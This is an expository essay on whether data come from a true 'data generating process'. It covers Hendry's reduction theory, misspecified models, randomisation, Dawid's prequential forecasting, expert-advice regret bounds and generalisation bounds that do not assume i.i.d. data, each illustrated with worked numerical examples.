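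The phrase "data generating process" came later. Shafer thinks it was "pretty much invented in our lifetime", during his and Dawid's careers, which would mean the 1970s or later. Dawid agrees that the wording seems recent, although the idea that nature generates data from a probability model was part of most of the statistics he learned as a student. They agree that nobody has written the history. Their dating fits the econometric literature. Sucarrat traces the systematic study of how models relate to economic reality to the 1970s and 1980s, and notes that Spanos was using the term by 1986.

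*Modelos Empiricos de Pos-Dupla Selecao por LASSO* (2025) reports that the textbook writers Davidson and MacKinnon prefer the term "data generating process" to "population" in econometrics. In their view, "population" suited statisticians who sampled the inhabitants of a city, but is only a metaphor in econometrics. This year's national income, for example, is not drawn from a collection of national incomes. The new term avoids an imaginary population, but nobody has observed the process it refers to either.

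### From a whole economy to one equation

The British econometrician David Hendry explains what this mechanism could be in his theory of reduction. The theory begins with a joint distribution of all the variables in an economy and simplifies it until a usable equation remains. *General-to-Specific Modeling*, by Campos, Ericsson and Hendry, divides the reduction into ten stages. A shop that sells umbrellas can illustrate the main ones.

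Suppose the full process covers only the weather and the shop's sales. The probability of a wet day is 0.65 after a wet day and 0.15 after a dry day, so 30% of days are wet in the long run. The shop has a good day with probability 0.9 in wet weather and 0.2 in dry weather.

An investigator records the sales but not the weather. Averaging over the weather gives a distribution for sales alone, in which a day is good with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41. Hendry calls the distribution of the variables under study the local data generating process.

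The investigator can write the probability of a whole sales record as the product of the probabilities of each day's result given the results before it. The probability of a good day is 0.54 after a good day and 0.32 after a bad one. This is because good sales suggest that it rained, and wet weather tends to last, not because customers care how the shop did yesterday.

Earlier days carry some information too. The probability is 0.59 after two good days, and 0.48 after a bad day followed by a good one. An investigator who decides to look back only one day will assign a probability of 0.54 in both cases, which loses information. Leaving out the weather lost no information about the pattern of sales.

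The investigator will probably also assume that these numbers stay constant. If the climate changed so that half of all days were wet, the proportion of good days would rise from 0.41 to 0.55, even though customers would respond to rain as before.

Reducing a real economy to a model involves further steps, such as adding individual purchases into totals, taking logarithms, and separating the variables to explain from those taken as given. At each step, Campos and colleagues ask whether the model still contains what the investigator wants to know. Someone who wants to know by how much rain raises the probability of a good day cannot recover the answer, 0.7, from a record of sales alone.

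The theory also changes the meaning of an equation's error term. An economic theorist adds the error to an equation as a disturbance, whereas the error in an equation fitted to data is whatever the chosen variables leave unexplained. Adding the weather to the sales equation, for example, would change its errors. Campos and colleagues therefore describe the errors and coefficients of fitted equations as derived from the data generating process and the investigator's choices.

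No investigator knows the local data generating process of a real economy. Hendry (2018), in *Deciding between alternative approaches in macroeconomics*, recommends starting with a general model large enough to contain that process, removing whatever proves unnecessary and testing the result. According to *Avoiding Malpractice in Econometrics* (2025), his software for doing this often starts with more candidate variables than observations.

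The umbrella example also shows that a true distribution depends on the chosen variables. If today is wet and sales are good, someone who recorded the weather will give good sales tomorrow a probability of 0.655, and someone who recorded only today's sales will give 0.54. Both numbers are correct for the information used. An objectivist can accept this, but must then explain which of them, if either, is *the* probability of good sales tomorrow.

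Each exact step in a reduction uses only the rules of probability. If Anna has coherent beliefs about the weather and the sales, she can average over the weather and break her beliefs about sales into daily forecasts in the same way. Reduction theory shows what follows if an economy has a full data generating process, but it gives no independent reason to think that an economy has one.

### Errors, stable patterns and targets

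One argument for the assumption is that much of statistics is hard to state without it. Suppose the tack's true θ is 0.7. Over all possible records of ten tosses, weighted by their probabilities, the observed proportion averages 0.7, so it is unbiased. Anna's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), averages 0.667, so it has a bias of −0.033, but its average squared error is smaller, 0.016 compared with 0.021. Both rules are consistent, meaning that with enough tosses they will very probably come as close to 0.7 as anyone likes. Bias, squared error and consistency are all defined here relative to the true θ, so it isn't clear what they would mean if there were no true θ.

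A subjectivist can reply that a bias calculation describes how an estimator would behave under each value of θ, and that nobody has to believe one of those values is true. But then there is no answer to how far the estimate 0.7 is from the truth, which is usually what people want to know.

Sometimes an estimate can be wrong even without a true data generating process. Dawid calls quantities such as the speed of light extrinsic parameters because they have meaning outside any model. A measurement of the speed of light can be wrong whether or not a distribution produced it. What he calls intrinsic parameters exist only as part of a model, and he says that followers of de Finetti put a coin's bias in this group. The argument from error therefore depends most on assuming a true data generating process when it concerns intrinsic parameters, whose existence is in dispute.

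Another argument is that stable patterns need an explanation. Suppose a tack lands point up 352 times in its first 500 tosses and 348 times in the next 500. If the tosses are i.i.d. with θ = 0.7, the two proportions will differ by more than 0.06 only about 4% of the time, so their agreement is unsurprising. Anna's exchangeable beliefs may also lead her to expect agreement, but her expectation doesn't explain why the proportions agreed.

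This is a good argument, but the explanation may not need to be a probability distribution. The tack kept the same shape and weight, and the same person tossed it in much the same way. An objectivist can say that the distribution summarises how those facts produce stable proportions. That is more plausible for the tack than for London's homicides. A Poisson distribution fitted the daily homicide counts, but the group that applied it did not believe that murders happen that way.

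The argument is weakest where patterns break down, as they often do in economics. Hendry's example is the year-on-year change in Japanese exports, which looked well behaved from 2000 to 2008 and then dropped by 70% in 2008–09. He concludes that the local process changes over time. A changing process allows for the collapse, but if it can change at any date, it no longer explains why a pattern lasts.

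Finally, a true process gives modellers a target. Hendry calls the local process the appropriate target for choosing a model, because knowing the distribution of the chosen variables is the best anyone can do with them. Betancourt (2015), in *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison*, calls the existence of a data generating process the most fundamental assumption behind any inference, but declines to say whether the process is part of reality or only a way of thinking about it. If it can be only a way of thinking, modellers can aim at it without believing that it exists, so the argument supports the assumption's usefulness more than its truth.

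### The nearest member of a wrong model

Betancourt expects that a practical model will rarely, if ever, contain the true process. What are statisticians estimating when their model is misspecified? The usual answer is the member of the model that lies nearest to the true distribution, where "nearest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) the probability under the model, the divergence is

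KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)],

with the sum running over all possible outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a tack with a true θ of 0.7, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.022 for a forecaster who says 0.6 and 0.082 for one who says 0.5.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time and a forecaster is certain of heads. With the true process first, the divergence is infinite because the forecaster gave tails zero probability, whereas with the forecast first it is only 0.69 nats. Betancourt puts the true process first for this reason.

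Calculating the divergence requires knowing the true distribution, but the difference between two divergences can be estimated from data. The part that depends only on p cancels, leaving the average logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts. In the ten tosses, the forecaster who said 0.6 beats the one who said 0.5 by 0.7 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.061 per toss. This equals the gap between 0.082 and 0.022, allowing for rounding, because seven of the ten tosses landed point up.

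In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White proved that, under fairly general conditions, as the sample grows the maximum likelihood estimate from a misspecified model approaches the parameter value with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. Bayesian posteriors usually concentrate around the same value, provided the prior doesn't exclude it.

Suppose a machine makes a coin alternate strictly between heads and tails, starting with heads. A statistician fits an i.i.d. model with an unknown probability θ of heads. The true process gives the record HTHTHTHTHT a probability of 1, while the model gives it θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵. This is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/1,024, so the model is closest to the true process at that value. As the record grows, the estimate of θ approaches 1/2, but the fitted model still gives heads a probability of about 1/2 on each toss, even though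 every toss is predictable.

More data make the statistician more confident about θ without improving the forecasts. With a uniform prior, the posterior for θ after 1,000 tosses has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.016, but the statistician still forecasts each toss no better than chance. A model that let each result depend on the previous one would soon predict almost perfectly.

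The value 1/2 is still correct in one way, since half the tosses are heads, but no toss has a probability of 1/2 under the true process. For the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, the model gives a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, although the number is certain to be 50. Which member is nearest therefore depends on both the process and the chosen model, and that member may be useful for some purposes but not others.

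### When people build the mechanism

People sometimes know the data generating process because they made it, most clearly in a computer simulation. In one study, the econometrician Bruce Hansen drew 100,000 artificial samples of 200 observations from processes he had specified, and fitted various models to them. He knew the right answers, so he could measure how far each model's estimates were from them.

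Even in a computer simulation, the randomness usually comes from a deterministic formula whose output looks irregular. Anyone who knew the formula and its starting number could predict every observation. The process is "true" in the sense that the program's output has the specified frequencies and no detectable patterns. De Finetti would have compared this output with his table of the digits of π.

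Random sampling also supplies known probabilities. Suppose a shelter houses ten women, four of whom want restraining orders, and a researcher draws three names from a hat. There are 120 possible samples, all equally probable if the draw is fair. Twenty of them contain no woman who wants an order, 60 contain one, 36 contain two and four contain three. The average proportion over all 120 samples is 0.4, the same as in the shelter, so the sample proportion is unbiased. The researcher needs no theory of why women want restraining orders, because only the draw is random.

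Random allocation in an experiment works similarly. Suppose doctors choose four of eight patients by lot and treat them. There are 70 possible choices. The treated patients recover in 3, 4, 5 and 6 days, and the others in 7, 8, 9 and 11. If the treatment made no difference to anyone, each patient would have taken the same time to recover in either group, and the lottery happened to pick the four who would recover fastest. Only one of the 70 choices does that, so its probability is 1/70, or about 0.014. Either the treatment affected someone's recovery time or an improbable allocation occurred.

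The probability in this calculation comes entirely from the lottery, so we don't need to assume that recovery times follow any distribution at all or that the patients resemble one another.

Subjectivists can also accept the figure of 1/70, since nearly everyone who trusts the lottery regards all 70 allocations as equally probable. The two sides may disagree later if the four treated patients turn out to be the four youngest. The probability of the allocation was still 1/70, but a subjectivist who expects young people to recover faster no longer finds the result surprising, even if the treatment does nothing. An objectivist can answer that the lottery made such a coincidence improbable, and that doctors who worry about age should draw lots separately within each age group.

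These probabilities alone can't predict what a ninth patient will do. The doctors did not choose the eight patients by lot from everyone with the illness, so applying the result to other people requires an assumption that the lottery doesn't justify.

### Data that nobody randomised

Some data come from something close to a lottery, such as which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits. But most data in economics, and much of the data in medicine and the social sciences, do not. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), for example, assumes that a process generates the daily returns of the CAC 40, an index of large French companies, and describes such assumptions as "the strongest and least credible" that empirical researchers make. It also initially assumes that each day's return is independent of the previous day's, but warns that this fails for time series.

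Haavelmo wanted economists to choose a theory together with a "design of experiments" that would have produced the data they passively observe. Hendry identifies this design with the local data generating process. The comparison with experiments is helpful, but economists only imagine a lottery like the one the doctors actually held.

Spanos's *Where do statistical models come from?* offers a partial substitute for experimental controls, which keep systematic influences out of the errors. Someone with observational data can base the model on enough past information that the errors show no systematic pattern. For the umbrella shop, a constant forecast of 0.41 leaves a pattern in the errors because good days tend to follow good days. Basing the forecast on yesterday's sales removes most of that pattern. For the alternating coin, basing the forecast on the previous toss removes the errors altogether.

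This procedure can expose a bad model, which is an advantage over simply declaring that the data are a random sample. It is weaker than randomisation, because a lottery fixes the probabilities before anyone looks at the data, whereas an investigator who finds no pattern in the errors may have missed one. Even without finding a pattern, the investigator can still doubt that a distribution produced the data.

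### The debate among econometricians

According to Hoover (2005), econometricians concentrated on techniques from the 1950s until about 1980 and paid less attention to larger conceptual questions. Then arguments about method revived, and Hendry's approach was one of the main subjects.

The American econometrician Edward Leamer doubted what Hendry's tests could show. Leamer (1989) repeated an earlier quip that the approach looked like adding and removing variables "stepwise (better known as unwise)". He debated method with Hendry and Dale Poirier in *A Conversation on Econometric Methodology* (Hendry, Leamer and Poirier, 1990). Poirier, who represented a third position, had contrasted subjectivist and frequentist attitudes in *Frequentist and Subjectivist Perspectives on the Problems of Model Building in Economics* (1988).

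Campos and colleagues cite the 1990 exchange for Leamer's worry about applying tests repeatedly while simplifying a model. A correct model that faces eleven independent tests, each with a 5% probability of a false alarm, will fail at least one about 43% of the time. If the investigator keeps revising the model until it passes all eleven, the passes are no longer strong evidence that it is correct, because the investigator would not have stopped without them.

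Campos and colleagues reply that the tests have two uses. The investigator tests the general model once, and those results have their ordinary meaning. During simplification, the investigator uses the same tests only to guard against removing something important. They also point to the economists Hoover and Perez, who automated the procedure, ran it on simulated data, and found that it did much better than the methods in an earlier comparison.

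The simulations are a good response to Leamer's worry about reliability, but only for cases in which a true process exists because the researchers wrote one. They can't show that an economy has such a process. A subjectivist makes the more basic objection that there is no true model to find.

Faust and Whiteman (1997), in *General-to-Specific Procedures for Fitting a … Structural Model to the DGP*, make a different criticism of Hendry's school. They consider its way of fitting data a pragmatic response to short records in which each figure depends on earlier ones, but object that its members treat an equation that passes enough tests as a guide to economic structure. Their example is an equation for US money demand that passed all eleven tests its developers reported.

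Rain causes both umbrella sales and road accidents, so a correct local process for these two variables would make accidents more probable on days with high umbrella sales. Every test might confirm this, but closing the umbrella shop would not prevent accidents. Policymakers usually want to know what would happen if they changed something, and a true distribution of the observed variables may not be enough to predict that.

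*Challenges for Econometric Model Selection* (Hansen, 2005) lists "assuming a true data generating process" among four conceptual errors in standard methods. Hansen objects to assuming that the true process is one of the candidate models, though the phrase could be read as denying that such processes exist. He still refers to a true process, which he thinks probably changes over time, and he wants models to approximate it.

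Whether the true process is among the candidate models affects which criterion is better for choosing one. Two common criteria, AIC and BIC, both reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, and BIC's penalty is heavier except in very small samples. With enough data, BIC will select the true process if it is among the candidates, but it tends to choose too simple a model if it isn't. AIC does not reliably select the true process even when it is a candidate, but it has some optimal properties as a method of approximation.

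Hansen also argues that the best approximation depends on what the model is for. In one of his simulations, each value is half the previous value, plus a new random shock, minus 0.9 times the previous shock. He fitted models that predict each value from earlier ones. The best number of earlier values to include was ten for estimating the effect of a shock two periods later, and zero for estimating the effect six periods later. The true effects are −0.2 and −0.0125. A model that assumes the second is zero is almost right, and estimating it from 200 observations adds more error than it removes.

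Hendry's position answers some of this criticism. He also treats fitted models as simplifications, and his local process can change from one date to the next. His method includes many indicator variables to allow for sudden shifts at unknown times. He can object to judging a model by a single purpose on the grounds that people use the same model to describe data, test theories, guide policy and make forecasts. He argues that forecasting success in particular does not reliably separate good models from bad ones.

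He has less to say against Hansen's central point, which is that starting with a very general model makes it more likely, but doesn't guarantee, that the model contains the local process. Hansen adds that plausible models often give confidence intervals that don't overlap, and that the usual calculations ignore the uncertainty about which model to use.

### A history that happens once

Sucarrat argues that Hendry's theory fits badly with three ordinary beliefs about history: its course is not determined in advance, it does not repeat itself, and the future depends on the past. The theory describes an economy whose mechanism stays regular for a while and then changes, but gives no probabilistic account of the changes. Hendry also starts from a complete set of variables relevant to the economy. Sucarrat doubts that such a set is finite and quotes David Lewis on the causes of a car crash, which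 include the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, each with causes of its own.

Sucarrat assigns probabilities to entire possible histories. The event that 10% of the labour force is unemployed in March is then the set of all possible histories in which that happens. Economists don't have to assume stable regularities at the start, because a regularity may hold in some histories and not in others. They also don't have to list every relevant variable, since choosing variables means choosing which sets of histories to study. Sucarrat regards the histories that don't happen as useful mental constructions, but interprets their probabilities as objective propensities.

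This is a more consistent account of what a full data generating process would be, but it makes the problem of evidence harder because only one history happens. Haavelmo's joint distribution already had this feature, since he treated a whole data set as a single observation.

Suppose the ten thumbtack results were 1101110110. The i.i.d. distribution with θ = 0.7 gives this record a probability of 0.00222. A distribution that gives this record probability 1 fits far better, but nobody would take it seriously, because anyone could construct such a distribution for any record after seeing it. Still, the ten results alone don't rule it out. If we assume θ is the same on every toss, the record counts as ten observations of one thing. Similarly, an economist who assumes an equation stays constant can treat fifty years of figures as repeated evidence about it.

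An objectivist can fairly reply that scientists often draw conclusions about unique events, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, by preferring simple explanations that also account for other facts. The i.i.d. distribution is simple, and it applies to the eleventh toss as well as the first ten. The distribution made up to fit the record can be extended to predict either result on the eleventh toss, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other. The i.i.d. distribution would soon predict new tosses better than almost any such extension, and anyone could compare the predictions without deciding whether a distribution had produced the tosses.

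## Prediction and learning without a true process

Philip Dawid thinks statisticians should judge models by comparing their predictions with what happens, because he doesn't believe that probability distributions produce data. "I think there's just data," he told Vovk and Shafer. In his view, the models people build to understand data contain probabilities, but there are no probabilities in nature.

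Dawid describes three settings. In the classical setting, people believe the model. They are sure that one value of θ is right for the thumbtack but don't know which, so they work out how a method would behave under each. In the working-model setting, they use a model to find a method but don't assume that the model is true when they judge the method. For example, Anna might derive her rule (k + 1)/(n + 2) from the i.i.d. model and then check it on tosses that may not be i.i.d. In the worst-case setting, they assume no distribution and ask how badly a method could do on any possible data. Dawid considers the worst-case setting the right one philosophically, which he says leaves him "very out of kilter" with most of his colleagues.

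### Judging forecasts by what happened

Dawid sees little point in inferring an unknown mean if nobody will ever learn whether the inference was right. He would rather forecast the next observation, because he can check the forecast. He took this emphasis partly from de Finetti, who lectured at University College London early in Dawid's time there.

In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) called his approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster gives a probability for the next outcome, sees what happens, then does the same for the one after. In *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid treats data as "just one darned thing after another", a line about history he borrows from Mark Twain. No observation contributes to its own forecast, so a model can't look good just because someone fitted it to the data it is predicting.

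In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk judge such a series of forecasts by the weak prequential principle. Under this principle, any measure of how well the forecasts agree with the outcomes should depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed, not on what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.

Suppose Anna and Felix both give a probability of 1/2 that the first toss of a tack will land point up. It does, and both then say 2/3 for the second toss. If the first toss had landed point down, Anna would have said 1/3 and Felix 0.9. So before any tosses, Anna's probability that the second toss would land point up was 1/2, and Felix's was about 0.78. An examiner who compared the second result with those earlier probabilities would rate the two differently, which the principle rules out because the forecasts they actually made were identical.

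The earlier probabilities can also be a poor guide to how well someone forecasts. Before any tosses, Anna gives every toss a probability of 1/2 of landing point up. If the tack then lands point up 700 times in 1,000, those probabilities look bad, but her forecasts were good, because they soon moved close to 0.7.

A test can satisfy the principle and still measure how surprising a forecaster's errors are. The examiner calculates p(1 − p) for each forecast p and continues until these numbers add up to some large total B. The examiner then subtracts each forecast from its outcome (1 or 0), adds up the differences, divides the sum by √B and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. For example, a weather forecaster who says 70% every day adds 0.21 a day and reaches B = 21 after 100 days. If it rained on 60 of those days, the differences add up to −10, and −10/√21 is about −2.2.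 Someone who accepted the forecasts would expect a result at least this far from 0 only about 3% of the time.

The forecasts may change from day to day and depend on the past in any way, and many joint distributions are consistent with them. For large B, the comparison with the normal distribution holds approximately under all of these distributions. Dawid and Vovk's strong prequential principle requires a test's reference distribution to hold under every such distribution, and they find it remarkable how many useful tests satisfy the principle.

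They also turn the test into a game that needs no underlying distribution. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's odds, without ever risking debt. Suppose the gambler thinks 60% is a better forecast of rain than 70%. One strategy multiplies the gambler's money by 0.6/0.7 on each wet day and by 0.4/0.3 on each dry day. After 60 wet days and 40 dry ones, the £1 has become about £9.60. According to the forecaster's probabilities, the gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £100, so a gambler who gets that far has strong evidence against the forecasts. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) adopts Dawid's further requirement that such betting tests agree with ordinary probability theory, whatever generating distribution people imagine.

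The approach works best when people forecast one step ahead. If a forecaster predicts the weather a week ahead every day, several forecasts are always unresolved, and one wet spell can make all of them wrong. How strongly the errors are correlated depends on a joint distribution that can't be determined from the forecasts. Dawid admits week-ahead prediction is important and that he doesn't know how to handle it. He also calls the prequential principle "rather vague", and thinks few people besides Vovk and Shafer have taken it seriously.

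### Learning from ten forecasters

A test can show that forecasts were bad, but not how to make good ones. The best-known method for making good forecasts in the worst-case setting is prediction with expert advice.

Suppose Anna hears ten weather forecasters every morning and then makes her own forecast. In the evening, everyone receives a penalty between 0 and 1, such as the squared error that de Finetti used. Anna's regret is her total penalty minus that of the forecaster with the lowest total. She wants to keep her regret small without assuming anything about the weather or the forecasters.

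Copying the forecaster with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose there are two forecasters, one who always says that rain is certain and one who always says that it's impossible. The weather alternates between dry and wet, starting with a dry day, and Anna copies the first forecaster whenever their records are equal. She is wrong every day. After 1,000 days, her total penalty is 1,000, while each forecaster's is 500.

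Anna does much better if she takes a weighted average of their forecasts and changes the weights gradually. Every forecaster starts with a weight of 1. After each round, she multiplies each weight by e^(−η × penalty), where η (eta) is a small number that she chooses in advance. In the example with two forecasters, her penalty would be about 260, because she would say roughly 50% every day.

In general, if there are N forecasters and T rounds, and the penalty is convex, as squared error is, her regret is at most

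(ln N)/η + Tη/8.

We can prove this by following the sum of the weights, which starts at N. At the end, the sum is at least the best forecaster's weight, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that forecaster's total penalty. In each round, the sum becomes at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was, where ℓ is Anna's penalty in that round. This follows from an inequality about averages of numbers between 0 and 1. If L is Anna's total penalty, then taking logarithms gives

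−ηL* ≤ ln N − ηL + Tη²/8,

and rearranging gives the bound on L − L*.

The first term in the bound is the price of not knowing at the start which forecaster is best, and it is smaller if Anna adjusts her weights quickly. The second is the price of overreacting to each day's results, and it is smaller if she adjusts them slowly. As *MetaCURL* (2024) records, choosing η = √(8 ln N/T) balances them and gives

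regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and Anna's regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 a round. The bound per round shrinks as T grows and depends only weakly on the number of forecasters. With 1,000 forecasters instead of ten, the bound on her total regret would be about 59.

The penalties may even come from an opponent who knows Anna's method and wants her to do badly. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) applies the result to auctions, where a bidder's losses depend on what rivals do. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) gives the version for losses between 0 and L, in which the second term becomes TL²η/8.

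Bayes' theorem is the special case of the weighting method in which η = 1 and the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Multiplying a weight by e^(−penalty) then means multiplying it by p, as in Bayes' theorem. The probability that Anna gives to the whole record is the average of the ten forecasters' probabilities, so it is at least a tenth of the highest of them. Her regret is therefore at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however many rounds there are.

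Anna's thumbtack rule has a similar guarantee. Her probability for any record of n tosses is at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that the best fixed θ gives it, so her regret is at most ln(n + 1). This bound is about 2.4 for ten tosses and 6.9 for 1,000. It holds for every possible record, so she can defend the rule without believing that the tack has a θ or that the tosses are exchangeable.

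All these guarantees are relative to the best of the options being compared. If the tack strictly alternated, the best fixed θ would be 1/2, and doing nearly as well as that would be no achievement. Similarly, if all ten forecasters are poor, Anna is guaranteed only that she won't do much worse than the best of them.

### What a completely general process adds

Dawid noticed that the working-model and worst-case settings often lead to the same mathematics. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (Dawid and Tewari, 2020) proves an exact version of this for rules that sort cases into two kinds.

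Suppose a hospital wants to learn a cut-off for a blood test and diagnose everyone above it as ill. A set of rules, such as all possible cut-offs, is learnable if some method, given enough data, gets as close as we like to the performance of the best rule in the set.

If the patients are i.i.d., cut-offs are easy to learn. Suppose for simplicity that some cut-off separates healthy from ill patients perfectly. The hospital can place its own cut-off anywhere between the highest healthy reading and the lowest ill reading it has seen. After 99 patients, it will misdiagnose the next one only if that patient has the highest healthy reading or the lowest ill reading of all 100, which has probability at most 2/100.

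In the worst case, cut-offs are impossible to learn. Suppose the readings lie between 0 and 1, the first is 0.5, and whatever the hospital diagnoses is wrong. If the patient was healthy, the cut-off must be at least 0.5 and the next reading is 0.75; if the patient was ill, the next reading is 0.25. Each new reading halves the interval in which the cut-off could lie, and each diagnosis is wrong again. After 20 patients the hospital has made 20 mistakes, yet some cut-off would have diagnosed all of them correctly. A hospital that diagnosed by tossing a coin would still be wrong about half the time.

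Dawid and Tewari consider a requirement that seems to lie between these cases. A probability distribution produces the data, and the method has to work for any such distribution, with any kind of dependence and change over time. They prove that a set of rules is learnable under this requirement exactly when it is learnable in the worst case. Cut-offs are therefore not learnable here either.

A distribution can give probability 1 to a single sequence, so a method that forecasts well under every distribution must also forecast well on every sequence. The converse is harder to prove and relies on the fact that, in learnable sets, the gaps between actual and expected losses average out under any distribution.

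The two requirements still differ in which methods work. If the hospital only has to choose a rule at the end, it can pick the one with the fewest mistakes. If it has to diagnose patients as they arrive, this method can fail, just as copying the leading forecaster failed for Anna.

The theorem weakens one argument for a true data generating process. An objectivist might say that some distribution must have produced the data, even if we know nothing about it. But that assumption alone helps this kind of learning no more than assuming nothing. What helps is restricting the process, for example by assuming that the patients are i.i.d., and the objectivist has to defend that restriction.

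### Counting the possible samples

In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2026) try to keep the benefits of i.i.d. sampling without assuming a distribution when making predictions about people. They accept that a generating distribution can be a useful idealisation for gambling devices and random number generators. In social settings, they replace it with a finite population that includes both the people already observed and those the model will later be used on. The observed people are then a sample drawn without replacement, since the same case is never seen again.

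A population of 20 people, ten of whom commit a crime, can be split into two halves in 184,756 ways. In 151,704 of these splits, or 82%, each half contains four, five or six offenders. If 100 of 200 people are offenders, the proportion of offenders in each half is between 40% and 60% in about 99.7% of splits. Most ways of dividing a large population would therefore produce the steady crime rates that impressed Quetelet, without any law governing individual behaviour.

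Höltgen and Williamson extend this to learning by adapting a classical theorem of Vladimir Vapnik's. They take l cases for training and leave at least as many others. For a set of rules with flexibility h, they count the splits in which some rule's error rate differs by more than ε between the training cases and the rest. The proportion of such splits is less than

9 × (2l)^h/h! × e^(−ε²l/4).

Flexibility here means the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 1 for cut-offs. If the hospital has 20,000 patients and trains on 10,000, the error rates differ by more than 10 percentage points in fewer than 3 splits in a million. This bound holds for all cut-offs at once, including whichever one the hospital picks after seeing the training data.

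The bound is useful only for large samples. With 1,000 training cases it is well over 1, so it rules out nothing, since a proportion can't exceed 1. The corresponding bound for i.i.d. data has nearly the same form and the same weakness, so we lose little here by replacing the distribution with a population.

Someone still has to choose the population, and the choice can change predictions for individuals even when it has little effect on overall accuracy. Höltgen and Williamson trained models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, some on census data from 2017 and others on data from 2014 to 2017. The two sets of models were about equally accurate on data from 2018, but for roughly 10% of people, the predictions of the best-tuned models differed by 10% or more.

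### Measuring how different new data are

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, don't count samples. They start with two particular data sets, one for fitting a model and one for evaluating it, and prove bounds of the form

error on new data ≤ error on old data + dissimilarity of the two data sets.

For example, suppose a model predicts y as f₁x₁ + f₂x₂, and the old data contain one case, with x = (1, 0) and y = 2. Many pairs (f₁, f₂) fit this case, and a common method is to choose the pair with the smallest f₁² + f₂², which is (2, 0). For a new case with x = (1, 0.1) and y = 2.3, the model predicts 2, so its squared error is 0.09.

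Raginsky and Recht's bound multiplies two numbers. The first is the squared distance from the new x to the line through the origin and the old x, which is 0.1², or 0.01. The second is the increase in the sum of squares needed to fit both cases. The smallest pair that fits both is (2, 3), which raises the sum of squares from 4 to 13, an increase of 9. The product is 0.09, which is exactly the error. A model therefore does well on new cases if they closely resemble old ones, or if a rule that is nearly as simple fits both.

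A result about classification is more surprising. Suppose that 1,000 points lie within distance 1 of the origin, and that a line through the origin separates two kinds of points with a gap of at least 0.2 on each side. We remove one point, find the line through the origin with the widest gap for the other 999, use it to classify the removed point, and repeat this for every point. This procedure misclassifies at most (1/0.2)², or 25, of the 1,000 points. With a million points the limit would still be 25. The result follows from geometry alone, so it holds however the points arose.

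Only the last step of the argument uses probability. If the points are i.i.d., each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the last to arrive, so a classifier trained on the other 999 misclassifies the last one with probability at most 25/1,000, or 2.5%. Raginsky and Recht show that the resulting bound matches the best possible for such problems. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved the inequality in 1974. They assumed i.i.d. data from the start, although the main step didn't need it.

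Raginsky and Recht argue that nobody can verify, even in principle, that data are independent draws from a fixed, unknown distribution. They also object to how machine-learning researchers use the phrase "out of distribution". When a model fails on new data, researchers use the phrase to explain the failure, and when it succeeds, they praise its ability to adapt to a new distribution. By contrast, people can often calculate the distance between two data sets.

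### Models that produce similar data

The statistician Laurie Davies rejects the idea of a true process but still uses probability models. In a 2014 book that Hennig quotes at length, Davies says that there is a true amount of copper in a sample of water, but no true value of a model's parameter. There may be a physical truth behind the data, but it would be far more complex than any probability model and different for every observation. For Davies, a model should therefore approximate the data rather than a hidden mechanism, and it is adequate if typical data sets simulated from it look like the real data.

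By this standard, the Poisson distribution is an adequate model of London's daily homicide counts. Several models can be adequate for the same data. Davies measures how close a model is to the data themselves, so it no longer matters which distribution is nearest to the true process.

Whether data "look like" they came from a model depends on which features of the data matter. Hennig considers a sequence of 50 zeros, 50 ones, 50 zeros and 50 ones. If each result is independently 0 or 1 with probability one half, this sequence is exactly as probable as any other sequence of 200 results, and it has a typical number of ones. But it contains only four unbroken runs, whereas simulated sequences would usually have between 86 and 115. The model is adequate if only the proportion of ones matters, but not if the order does.

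Hennig accepts that researchers have to decide which features matter for the purpose of their analysis, so adequacy is partly a matter of judgement. Adequacy also may not determine which model to use, because models that fit past data equally well may predict different futures. Hennig therefore wants researchers to use subject knowledge as well as data to choose a model.

Hennig also criticises de Finetti for treating the gap between models and reality as a problem only for objectivists. A person's actual uncertainty isn't an exact probability distribution either, so a subjectivist's probabilities are also a model. De Finetti could answer that coherence is a standard for opinions, not a description of them, but then both sides are using idealisations.

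### Exchangeability and the future

Höltgen and Williamson's theorem uses the number of ways to split a population, which is a matter of arithmetic and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The theorem therefore doesn't rely on exchangeability, even under another name.

Applying the theorem takes a further assumption. The hospital faces only one split, between the patients it has already seen and those it will see later, and it didn't choose this split at random. To conclude that its cut-off will probably work, the hospital has to treat the actual split as no more likely to be a bad one than any other split. That amounts to judging that the order of the patients doesn't matter. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that giving each draw the same probability would be "a notion of exchangeability" and an additional assumption.

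The assumption that the split between past and future data is typical can be wrong. Höltgen and Williamson cite research on US census data in which models that predict income became less accurate with each year after their training, so the split was evidently not typical. Assuming i.i.d. data would have led to the same mistake.

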